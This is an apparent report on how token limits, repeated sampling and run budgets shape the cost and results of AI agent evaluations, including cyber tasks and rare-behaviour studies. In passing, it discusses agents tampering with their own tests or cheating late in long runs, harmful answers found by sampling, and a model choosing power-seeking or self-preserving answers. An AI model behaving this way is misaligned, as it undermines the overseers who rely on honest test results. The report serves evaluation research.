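Bai and colleagues found that one run of a task could use up to 30 times as many tokens as another, but the most expensive of a model's four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Smékal ran each setting 15 times and found that costs typically varied by a factor of 1.34 around the average (the geometric standard deviation). If costs follow a lognormal distribution with that spread, the most expensive of four runs would cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, close to the typical twofold difference Bai and colleagues found.

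A twofold difference averages out over a few hundred runs. As with unusually long answers, rare and very expensive runs are a bigger problem because a pilot can miss them. Suppose 95% of runs cost $2 and the other 5%, in which the agent gets stuck, cost $40. The average is $3.90, so 3,000 runs cost $11,700. A pilot of ten runs has a 60% chance of containing no stuck run, and the group would then budget $6,000. If the pilot contains one stuck run, the estimate is $17,400 and the group may cut the study unnecessarily.

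Smékal found that pilot runs left much uncertainty about costs even when those costs were less extreme. He used runs at one setting to predict costs at other reasoning efforts and with other descriptions of the same task. To cover the true cost in 90% of settings, a budget had to be 1.9 times the prediction after one pilot run and 1.7 times after ten. Repeating one setting helped little because much of the error came from differences between settings. Median costs also ranged from $0.11 to $1.16 across his five tasks. Ten pilot runs spread over different tasks and settings are therefore probably more useful than ten runs of one task at one setting.

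The amount of detail in a task description also affects cost. Smékal compared full descriptions of programming tasks with versions that kept only a heading and a short account of what the user wanted. The shorter versions raised the average cost by 29.7%, with no measurable effect on the share of tasks solved. The increase ranged from 13% to 115% depending on the task. The average is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 5% to 59%, and the study tested only one model. Safety studies often compare prompts that contain different amounts of information, so their conditions may differ in cost.

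A spending limit on each run caps the total bill. With a $4 limit, 3,000 runs can't cost more than $12,000. But a limit can bias a comparison between conditions if runs in one condition reach it more often. Smékal first stopped runs at 60 turns, which cut off agents with sparse descriptions more often than the others. He had to repeat 112 runs with a limit of 120 turns, and 108 of them succeeded. In a safety study, the longest runs may also be the ones in which an agent struggles with a hard task and tries to cheat. Researchers should therefore report how many runs reached the limit in each condition.

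The order of the runs also matters. A group that finishes one condition before starting the next may run out of money with a complete baseline and nothing to compare it with. Weinberger and Hozez instead ran their conditions in randomized blocks. If each task has its own block, with one run from every condition, a study that stops early is smaller but still balanced.

### Costs beyond tokens

An agent that runs commands needs a sandbox, an isolated computer where its mistakes can't damage anything else. Anthropic gives each organization 1,550 free container hours a month and charges $0.05 an hour after that. Sandboxes for 3,000 two-hour runs in one month would cost about $220. OpenAI's price for 20 minutes depends on memory, from $0.03 with 1 GB to $1.92 with 64 GB. The same 3,000 runs would cost $540 with 1 GB and $8,640 with 16 GB, which is more than the $6,000 they would cost in tokens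 at $2 per run. A group can avoid these fees by running sandboxes on its own machines, but someone then has to maintain them.

Tasks in which the agent trains another model also need graphics processors. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour per processor, using four for eight hours adds $96, and the rent continues while the agent reads results or decides what to do next. Some providers also sell training directly. OpenAI charges $100 an hour to fine-tune its older o4-mini model, but is winding down the service and no longer accepts new users.

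Providers charge for failed runs as well as successful ones. The UK AI Security Institute examined 6,390 runs in which nine models each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. One model refused the task in about 30% of its runs, but the scaffold kept prompting it, and these runs reached about 800 messages. If a group has to replace 30% of its runs, each usable run costs 1.43 times the price of a single run.

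Published costs may also leave out experiments that never reach the paper. Weinberger and Hozez report roughly 5,500 runs but say that other experiments, including exploratory, tuning and superseded ones, used resources "well beyond" those runs. They give no total.

Finally, someone has to read the transcripts, the full records of what the agents did. Many of those at the UK AI Security Institute exceeded 10,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a 10,000-word transcript takes 40 minutes to read, and 6,390 transcripts of that length would take more than two years of full-time work. The institute's staff read a sample, searched for set phrases, and had a language model label messages from a subset of tasks. They first noticed the refusals while reading the sample. A simple plot of transcript lengths, which uses no tokens, then showed how common the refusals were in one model's runs.

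Long runs also make grading expensive, even though a grader model can read far more than a person. The final transcript of the 100-turn example has about 205,000 tokens, so one reading by Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs 41 cents, or $1,230 for 3,000 runs. Asking five questions in separate calls would cost about $2.05 per run without caching. Caching would cut that to about 59 cents, because the full price of reading the transcript would apply only once.

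## Task length and the token budget a test needs

An agent that hasn't finished its task can keep working for as long as the scaffold keeps calling the model, so researchers have to limit the tokens, turns, hours or dollars each run can use. The limit caps the cost, but it also determines which tasks the agent has a chance to finish, so a low score may reflect the limit more than the model's ability.

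### How a low limit produces a low score

Suppose an agent needs a million tokens for each hour that a task would take a skilled person, and would solve every task if left to finish. A researcher tests it on 100 tasks, with 25 each that would take the person half an hour, two hours, eight hours and twenty hours. If the researcher counts unfinished runs as failures, the agent scores 50% with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, 75% with 10 million and 100% with 25 million. The failures all come from the longest tasks, so someone who saw only the first score would wrongly conclude that the agent can't do eight-hour tasks.

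A low token limit can make a model look safer than it is in a study of bad behavior. Suppose an agent would tamper with its own tests in 10% of complete runs, always near the end. If the limit stops 40% of runs before that point, the measured rate of tampering falls to 6%. Excluding the unfinished runs brings the rate back to 10%, but only if tampering would have been equally common in those runs. Long runs often differ from short ones, so it is safer to count unfinished runs as a separate outcome.

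Many coding benchmarks have low spending limits, about $1 to $10 per task according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). One example in joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post by METR staff, is WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems. Each problem would take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars in labor, but agents spend at most a few dollars per run.

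Readers often can't tell what token budget a test used. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) checked 61 published sources, including system cards and leaderboards, for seven benchmarks. Of these sources, 42 gave no token budget and 34 didn't state the number of runs per task.

Raising the limit doesn't help if the agent stops before reaching it. PostTrainBench gives agents ten hours to train a small model, but joelbkr notes that several Claude and GPT models stop after two to four hours on average, even though longer runs tend to score higher. A scaffold can prompt the agent to continue, but that changes the test conditions.

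### What larger budgets revealed in cyber tests

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in March 2026, reports how these limits affected hacking tasks in tests by AISI and Irregular, an AI security testing company. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. Both used some form of context compaction.

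About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Across all tasks, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(token budget)

Each doubling of the token budget therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, b, to the success rate. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. At that rate, raising the limit to 100 million tokens would add another 5.4 points, and raising it to 200 million would add 5.4 more. The pattern can't continue indefinitely, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

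Even with a 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs were fairly cheap, costing about $10 on average and less than $60 for the most expensive. Early finishes and cached input probably explain much of the low cost. At Claude Opus 5.5 prices, 50 million tokens of cached input would cost $10. Irregular's runs were also fairly cheap, with average costs per run ranging from under $1 on easy challenges to as much as $20 on most hard ones, though a few approached $100.

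Costs still add up over many tasks and repeated runs. AISI's full set has 71 short cyber tasks, so running each one five times at $10 per run would cost $3,550 per model, or $35,500 for ten models. A university group might be able to afford to test one model at that budget but not ten.

The results come only from cyber tasks, and AISI warns that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely. It also notes that METR's results suggest the same growth may not occur on all software tasks.

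AISI's later post *More compute, more capability* converts the institute's scores into time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. For the best models, the horizon on cyber tasks rose from roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

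The token limit also affected the measured rate of progress. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months, based on tests limited to 2.5 million tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gained more from the extra budget. A group that keeps its old limit to make results comparable over time may therefore underestimate how much each new model improves.

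MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* describes a similar pattern. In every period it examined, performance stopped improving past some number of tokens. That number grew over time, so a token limit that was more than enough last year can be too low for this year's models.

### Where more tokens helped and where they didn't

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, ran a broader test. In their main experiment, they tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on whether its answer was correct and five times without, for a total of 23,880 runs (398 tasks × 6 models × 2 conditions × 5 repeats). The experiment would have used about 329 billion tokens if every run had reached its token limit, but most runs ended much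 earlier.

All the models used the same simple scaffold, which summarized the history when it passed 130,000 tokens. An agent could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but a second model stopped the run after three consecutive answers with the same meaning, to avoid paying for loops.

For each benchmark, the table shows the average gain from raising the token limit above the usual one, or above the highest one where sources use several. The last column rescales each gain to a tenfold increase in tokens, assuming the logarithmic pattern, to make the rows easier to compare.

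| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual limit | Limit tested | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
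| HealthBench (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

TerminalBench appears to gain little, but its token limit rose by only 37%, and all six models were still improving when they reached it. HealthBench is the clearest case of more tokens not helping, since every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 tasks and varied a lot between models.

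McFadyen and colleagues also reused AISI's earlier results from two cyber benchmarks, again with five runs per task. The 71 short tasks had a token limit of 50 million, and all ten models were still improving at that point. The other benchmark, The Last Ones, is a single simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with a token limit of 100 million. Three of the five models tested on it were still improving at the token limit. Of the two that had leveled off, the older seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while the newer had already completed most of the attack.

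The scaffold already has to record why each run stopped, so a researcher can check at no cost how many recorded failures were really unfinished runs. Of the unsuccessful runs with feedback, 39% had run out of tokens on TerminalBench, compared with about 1% on SWE-Bench Pro, where nearly all the other failures were agents repeating the same answer. A researcher with both results and some money left would do better to raise the token limit on TerminalBench than on SWE-Bench Pro.

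Extra tokens seem to help most when the agent can use them to check its work, for instance by running a program or trying an exploit. HealthBench gives the agent no tools, but letting models submit more than one answer still raised the score by 14 points, nearly all of it within three submissions. McFadyen and colleagues credited each run with its best submission, even if the agent later replaced it with a worse one, so their curves could never fall as tokens increased. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores were lower on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench.

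Feedback also affected how much the extra tokens helped. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25 points when the scaffold gave the model feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when it didn't. Such feedback is realistic in a hacking test, because a real attacker can often see whether an exploit works, but someone relying on a model for medical advice usually doesn't get it.

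One long run also provides results for every smaller budget. If an agent solves a task after 8 million tokens in a run with a 50-million-token limit, the researcher can count it as a failure at 5 million and a success at 10 million. McFadyen and colleagues built all their curves this way, so they didn't have to pay for separate runs at each limit. The method assumes that the agent would have acted the same way under a smaller limit. METR notes that an agent might choose a different strategy if it knew its budget in advance, as a person would if given a day instead of a week. The method is less reliable if the prompt tells the agent how many tokens it can use.

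### Tokens and human working time

A researcher choosing a token limit needs to know roughly how many tokens the task will take. AISI compared the tokens agents needed with the time people needed, using 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. For each task, AISI used the lowest token count among the agents' successful runs. This is a reasonable estimate of the minimum work required, since it leaves out runs in which an agent went off track or got stuck.

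AISI fitted a power law, tokens ∝ (human time)^k, with k roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Individual tasks varied a lot around this trend.

AISI also gives round figures that don't fit the exponent. It estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take a person a minute, millions on one that would take an hour, and billions on one that would take a week. From a minute to an hour, task length increases 60 times and token use about 1,000 times, which implies an exponent of about 1.7. From an hour to a 40-hour week, the exponent is about 1.9.

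AISI describes the analysis behind these numbers as forthcoming and doesn't explain the difference in its post. One possible reason is the direction of the fit, which AISI doesn't specify. If it predicted human time from tokens, the exponent for tokens against time would be about 1.0 to 1.4, closer to the round figures but still too low. The fit also leaves out tasks that no agent solved. Many of these are probably long tasks that needed more tokens than the limit allowed, and including them would make the line steeper. The round figures may also describe ordinary runs rather than those that used the fewest tokens, or may just be imprecise.

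The direction of the fit makes a visible difference in *Think Fast* (2026), which studied the hardest questions that models can answer without writing out any reasoning. It measured difficulty both by human time and by the reasoning tokens OpenAI's o3-mini needed. A tenfold increase in tokens went with about a sevenfold increase in human time, and a tenfold increase in human time went with about 15 times as many tokens, an exponent of about 1.2 for tokens against time. These were short questions rather than agent runs, so the result is only weak evidence about long tasks.

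The exponent has a large effect on the budget for a long task. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and AISI found that no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour of expert time. With an exponent of 1.0, a 40-hour task would need 60 million tokens. The 100-turn run with caching in the previous section cost about 39 cents per million tokens. At that rate, one run of the 40-hour task would cost about $23 and 3,000 runs about $70,000. If the same task needed a billion tokens, one run would cost about $390 and 3,000 runs nearly $1.2 million.

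The longest available tests give some evidence about which estimate is more accurate. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, agents have to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a set of biology tools with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that the job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The agent therefore cost between $15 and $126 per week of human work, which is much closer to the $23 estimate than to the $390 one.

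This result is one success on a task with unusually clear instructions. The model may also have seen the original program in its training data. However, Epoch AI found that agents rebuilt several programs with no sign of having memorized them, and failed to rebuild others despite signs of memorization. Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the benchmark, the highest rate when Epoch AI published its results in June 2026.

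Other MirrorCode runs cost far more, including one on a large program that cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. For its current leaderboard, Epoch AI runs each of 30 tasks three times, with a limit of 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. Testing one model would cost about $22,600 if every run cost as much as the gotree run, and $234,000 at $2,600 per run. The 19-day run came from an earlier version of the test and would exceed the seven-day limit, so even this benchmark cuts off some very long attempts.

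Human time is much less useful for predicting how many tokens a particular task will use. Bai and colleagues studied a narrower range of tasks, all bug fixes, and found a rank correlation of only 0.32 between experts' difficulty ratings and token use. This is compatible with AISI's finding because AISI's tasks cover a much wider range of lengths and its figures count only the successful run that used the fewest tokens. A researcher can use an estimate of human time to choose between limits of 1 million and 100 million tokens, but needs a pilot to choose between 10 and 20 million.

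### Choosing a limit by the cost of a success

Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs, including failures, divided by the number of successes. If the average run costs C and succeeds with probability p, then:

cost per success = C ÷ p

With a very low token limit, hardly any runs succeed, so each success is expensive. Raising the limit at first increases successes faster than cost, so the cost per success falls. Eventually, in most of the runs still going, the agent has made a fatal mistake or can't solve the problem, and the cost per success rises again. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their harder tasks.

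The table gives a made-up example with 100 runs at 40 cents per million tokens. Runs stop when they succeed or reach the limit.

| Limit | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | 2 | $80 | $40 |
| 5 million | 12 | $191 | $16 |
| 10 million | 24 | $355 | $15 |
| 25 million | 34 | $781 | $23 |
| 50 million | 38 | $1,421 | $37 |

Cost per success is lowest with a limit of 10 million tokens. Researchers can find this limit from one set of long pilot runs by calculating what each run would have cost at every smaller limit.

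AISI suggests that the low point can give a good estimate of capability without overspending. That works for someone who wants as many successes as possible for their money. But a researcher testing whether a model can carry out an attack at all would miss 14 of the 38 successes in the example by stopping at 10 million tokens. Finding those 14 costs another $1,066, or $76 each. That may be worth the money if one success would change the conclusion, but may not be if the study only compares two prompts. The calculation is also of little use for studying behavior such as deception, unless the researcher counts each observed case as a "success".

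To measure the most a model can do, METR sets the token limit high enough that the success rate stops rising. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR runs each task six times and then checks whether the model had enough tokens. This avoids recording an unfinished run as a lack of ability, but it means paying for many tokens that don't change the result. Smaller groups can apply the same check to a pilot. If few failures reach the limit and doubling it adds almost no successes, the limit is probably high enough. AISI is trying to forecast results at large budgets from cheaper runs.

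A group can also divide the same budget among several shorter runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens, counting the task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. On SWE-Bench Pro, it helped only once the total budget passed about 23 million tokens, because with smaller budgets the shorter runs ended before the agent had made much progress. Newer models generally gained less from splitting than older ones.

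*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that, on a shape-packing puzzle with a total budget of 100 million tokens, three sessions worked better than one long session or ten short ones. They beat the long session by 264 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, which corresponds to winning about 82% of the time. They beat the ten short sessions by 355 points. The study also found that after the first few context compactions, agents improved no faster than the logarithm of the tokens they used, the same rate as independent attempts. At that point, starting again can be as useful as continuing. But a researcher studying how an agent behaves late in a long run can't replace that run with three shorter ones.

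### Do longer tasks cost more per hour of human work?

As models take on longer tasks, each run costs more. Researchers disagree about whether the cost rises faster than the length of the task. If an eight-hour task costs four times as much as a two-hour one, the cost per hour of human work stays the same. If it costs ten times as much, agents are becoming more expensive relative to people, and testing them at the limit of their ability will become harder to afford.

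Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, published in December 2025, examined a METR chart of how several models' time horizons grew with spending. He divided the cost of a task at a model's 50% horizon by the time a person would need for it. If a model reaches a horizon of h hours by spending c dollars per task, then:

hourly cost = c ÷ h

Ord called the point where this cost is lowest the model's sweet spot. Spending 1% more extends the horizon by more than 1% below that point and by less than 1% above it. He also marked a saturation point, where spending 10% more extends the horizon by only 1%.

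The sweet spots ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with about $120 an hour for METR's human engineers. Costs rose sharply as models approached their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or about $10 and $240 per task. o3's hourly cost reached $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation.

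Ord regards this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. The chart covered few models, and he didn't calculate a trend or plot costs against release dates. METR also estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from o1's prices, so Ord thinks their true costs might be several times lower.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, disagrees with Ord's interpretation. Writing for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, he points out that total cost can rise either because models cost more relative to a person doing the same task or because they take on larger tasks. He expects a model's costs to grow roughly in proportion to task length until the tasks approach the limit of its ability, and then to rise faster. A better model's costs would stay proportional up to longer task lengths, so it could do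 longer tasks at about the same fraction of human cost. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but his charts illustrate the argument with invented data.

His most specific objection is that the curves in the METR chart show how an agent scores when a researcher cuts it off early, which may be far from the best result it could achieve for that amount of money. An agent that submits nothing until the end of its run would score zero at every lower budget. Ord accepted this point but replied that a newer model can beat an older one at every level of spending and still have a more expensive sweet spot.

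AISI's later data support parts of both views. If the minimum number of tokens needed for a success grows with human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, tokens per human hour stay level or fall as tasks get longer, which fits Greenblatt's proportional range. But raising the best models' horizon from 2 to 14 hours took a 20-fold increase in the token limit, so the limit per hour of horizon nearly tripled, from 1.25 million to about 3.6 million tokens. These figures are limits, not average use, but the increase fits Ord's claim that the last part of a model's ability is the most expensive to reach.

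Some tasks give little return even on a large budget. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 on speeding up the training of a small language model that people had already heavily optimized. According to The Decoder, the agents made only small contributions. METR estimates that people spent about $2,500 for each 1% improvement, though it considers that figure very uncertain.

The cost of a safety study therefore depends on how close its tasks are to the limit of what the model can do. A study of how agents behave on routine work can use tasks the model finishes easily, where doubling the length should roughly double the cost. A study of the worst a model can do needs tasks near the limit, where cost rises faster than length. Suppose a group spends $6,000 on 3,000 runs of two-hour tasks and then moves to 14-hour tasks. At a constant hourly cost, the same number of runs would cost $42,000.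 If spending rose as fast as AISI's token limit, they would cost $120,000.

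## Repeated sampling and the cost of finding rare behaviour

Researchers run a model repeatedly on the same task under the same condition to measure how reliably it does something, to find out whether it ever does something rare, or to learn which step of a reasoning trace led to an answer. Five or ten runs per task can give a rough measure of reliability, but finding a rare behaviour can take thousands, and studying one reasoning trace in detail can take 10,000 continuations.

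### Measuring reliability

Two measures describe what happens when a model attempts the same task k times. pass@k ("pass at k") is the probability that at least one of the k runs succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the probability that all of them do. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

| Success rate per run | pass@8 | pass^8 |
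|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | less than 0.01% |
| 60% | 99.9% | 1.7% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 92% |

An attacker who can retry a hack needs only one success, so pass@k measures that danger better. For an agent that handles refunds, one bad run in eight may be unacceptable, so pass^k is more useful. If "success" means obeying a rule, 1 − pass^k is the probability of at least one breach in k runs. An agent that obeys a rule in 99% of runs has a 63% chance of breaking it at least once in 100 runs.

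pass@k was already common in tests of code generation when Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k. Their benchmark gives an agent a company's policy and tools for changing orders or bookings, while a second model plays the customer. The result mentioned earlier, a fall from about 61% in single runs to 25% for all eight, came from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, on the retail tasks.

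That is a large drop, but much smaller than the formula gives for a single task with a 61% success rate, where pass^8 would be 0.61^8, or 1.9%. The drop is smaller because tasks differ in difficulty and pass^8 is an average over all of them. Each row below describes an invented set of tasks with an average success rate of 61%.

| Set of tasks | pass^8 |
|---|---|
| Every task has a 61% success rate | 1.9% |
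| A quarter always succeed, the rest succeed 48% of the time | 25% |
| 61% always succeed, the rest always fail | 61% |

Requiring success in all eight runs excludes almost all tasks of medium difficulty and leaves those the model nearly always solves. The second row matches GPT-4o's results, though many other mixtures of task difficulty would too.

Researchers don't know the true success rate of each task, so they run it n times, count the successes c, and calculate what share of all possible groups of k runs contains only successes. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the estimates are:

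pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

For a task with 6 successes in 10 runs, 15 of the 45 possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 33%. Squaring the observed 60% success rate would give 36%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^2 on average.

Estimating pass^k takes at least k runs per task. For one model under one condition, pass^8 on the 115 retail tasks in τ-bench takes at least 920 runs, which would cost $1,840 at $2 per run or $9,200 at $10. Yao and colleagues used more runs to build the benchmark. They ran each retail task over 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo, at least 4,600 runs in total, and checked the tasks with low success rates for ambiguous instructions.

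Some groups run fewer repeats to save money. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts this kind of test to Southeast Asian languages, uses three runs per task and divides pass^3 by the single-run success rate. A ratio of 1 means the model solves the same tasks every time. Three runs are a weak test of consistency, because a model with a 90% success rate on a task passes all three 73% of the time but would pass eight in a row only 43% of the time.

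Repeated runs can change which model looks better. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh et al., 2026) tested seven models five times on each of 100 difficult software tasks, for 3,495 scored runs. Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved more tasks at least once than GPT-6 Astra did (47 against 36), but GPT-6 Astra fully solved more tasks in all five runs (15 against 9). Vrdoljak and colleagues selected tasks that are hard for current models, so both models are probably more consistent on ordinary work.

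A single run per task can't reveal this kind of difference, but *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that several well-known agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench and AgentBench, report single-run success rates. Repeated runs are still necessary with newer models. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

### How many runs it takes to see a rare behavior

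If a behavior occurs in a fraction p of runs, one run fails to show it with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all fail to show it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance, (1 − p)^n has to equal 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p). The top of that fraction is about −3, and when p is small the bottom is about −p, so:

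n ≈ 3 ÷ p

This is the rule of three. For a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 runs, the rule gives 3,000 runs, and the exact answer is 2,995. The table shows what these runs cost at three prices per run, excluding the cost of grading. The $10 price is close to the average cost of the UK AI Security Institute's long cyber runs.

| True rate | Runs needed | At $0.02 per run | At $2 per run | At $10 per run |
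|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | $0.60 | $60 | $300 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $6 | $600 | $3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $60 | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $600 | $60,000 | $300,000 |

A group that only wants one example can stop as soon as it finds one. With a limit of 3,000 runs and a true rate of 1 in 1,000, it would use about 950 runs on average, or $9,500 at $10 per run. It still needs to have $30,000 available, because it will spend the full amount if the behavior never appears.

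A few occurrences of a behavior give only a rough estimate of its rate. Three occurrences in 3,000 runs are compatible with any rate from about 1 in 4,800 to 1 in 340 (a 95% confidence interval). To measure the rate to within about 20%, a group needs around 100 occurrences. For a 1-in-1,000 behavior, that means 100,000 runs, which cost $2,000 at 2 cents each and $1 million at $10 each. Comparing two such rates takes even more runs.

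By the rule of three, a group that sees no occurrences in n runs can also claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. For 50 runs, this upper bound is about 6% (5.8% by exact calculation), since a higher rate would produce no occurrences less than 5% of the time. The group can't claim that the model never shows the behaviour, because a model that misbehaves in 1% of runs has a 61% chance of showing no misbehaviour in 50 runs.

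The bound also applies only to what the group sampled. If an agent misbehaves every time on 1 task in 100 and never on the others, running one randomly chosen task 3,000 times has a 99% chance of missing the behaviour, while running 300 different tasks once each has a 95% chance of finding it. If the agent instead misbehaves in 1% of runs on every task, 300 runs are equally likely to find the behaviour whether they repeat one task or cover many. A group that doesn't know which case it faces should therefore spread its runs over many tasks, then repeat the tasks that look suspicious.

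Repeating a request finds behavior that a single sample misses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the models' safety training. For each request, they compared a single answer, generated by always picking the most likely next token, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

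| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The experiment produced 3.13 million answers per model. Generating that many short answers with Claude Opus 5.5 would cost about $21,000 without reasoning and about $630,000 with the 9,700-token reasoning traces from the earlier example.

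Some of the increase could come from grading errors. If a grader model wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless answers. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their grader can make mistakes.

Checking wrong flags also takes time in agent studies. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 1% of transcripts, and the behavior occurs once in 1,000 runs. In 3,000 runs, the grader would flag about 30 harmless transcripts along with the 3 real cases. At 40 minutes for each 10,000-word transcript, someone would need 22 hours to check them all.

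### Estimating rare rates from smaller samples

A group that can't afford enough runs to see a behavior may still be able to estimate its rate. Each query has its own probability of producing the behavior, and most of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures the probability for each query in a small set and uses the results to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set.

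They first convert each query's probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Among the highest scores, the share of queries above a given score should follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log(share of queries with a score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores and extends the line to a share of 1 in n, which gives the expected probability for the worst of n queries. On this line, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the logarithm of the worst probability by the same factor. For example, if the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10^−4 and the worst of 1,000 has 10^−3, the exponent has shrunk to three quarters of its size. The forecast is then 10^−2.25 (about 1 in 180) for 10,000 queries and about 10^−1.69 (1 in 49) for 100,000.

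The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the ones users will send. An attacker who learns from each refusal breaks this assumption. The method also assumes that the small set has enough queries to show the shape of the extreme tail, but a fit to ten points depends heavily on which queries happen to be in the set.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. But some forecasts were far off, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts understated the risk in 34% of cases,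 compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

They also forecast how often different system prompts (standing instructions) would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. For the worst system prompt on each question, the forecast probability was off by 5 percentage points on average. Choosing between two written answers is much simpler than acting as an agent, so this result may not carry over to agent runs. In all their experiments, the larger set was at most 1,000 times the size of the smaller one, so forecasts for billions of queries remain untested.

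Most of these experiments were cheap because they measured the probability of one fixed answer, which takes a single pass through the model. Harmful answers can take many other forms, and covering those requires repeated sampling. Jones and colleagues did this on a smaller scale with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million answers in total. Their forecasts of whether the worst query would produce the behaviour more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

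An outside group that tested 1,000 queries with 100 samples each would need 100,000 runs, costing $2,000 at 2 cents per run or $200,000 at $2 per run. Forecasting reduces the number of queries but still requires many samples of each one. Jones and colleagues suggest dropping queries early if they are unlikely to be among the riskiest, since only the ten highest scores affect the fit.

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples per query with importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by steering it, which means adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations so that harmful answers become more common. They sample from the unsafe version and correct for the change by giving each harmful answer a weight:

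weight = probability of the answer under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe version

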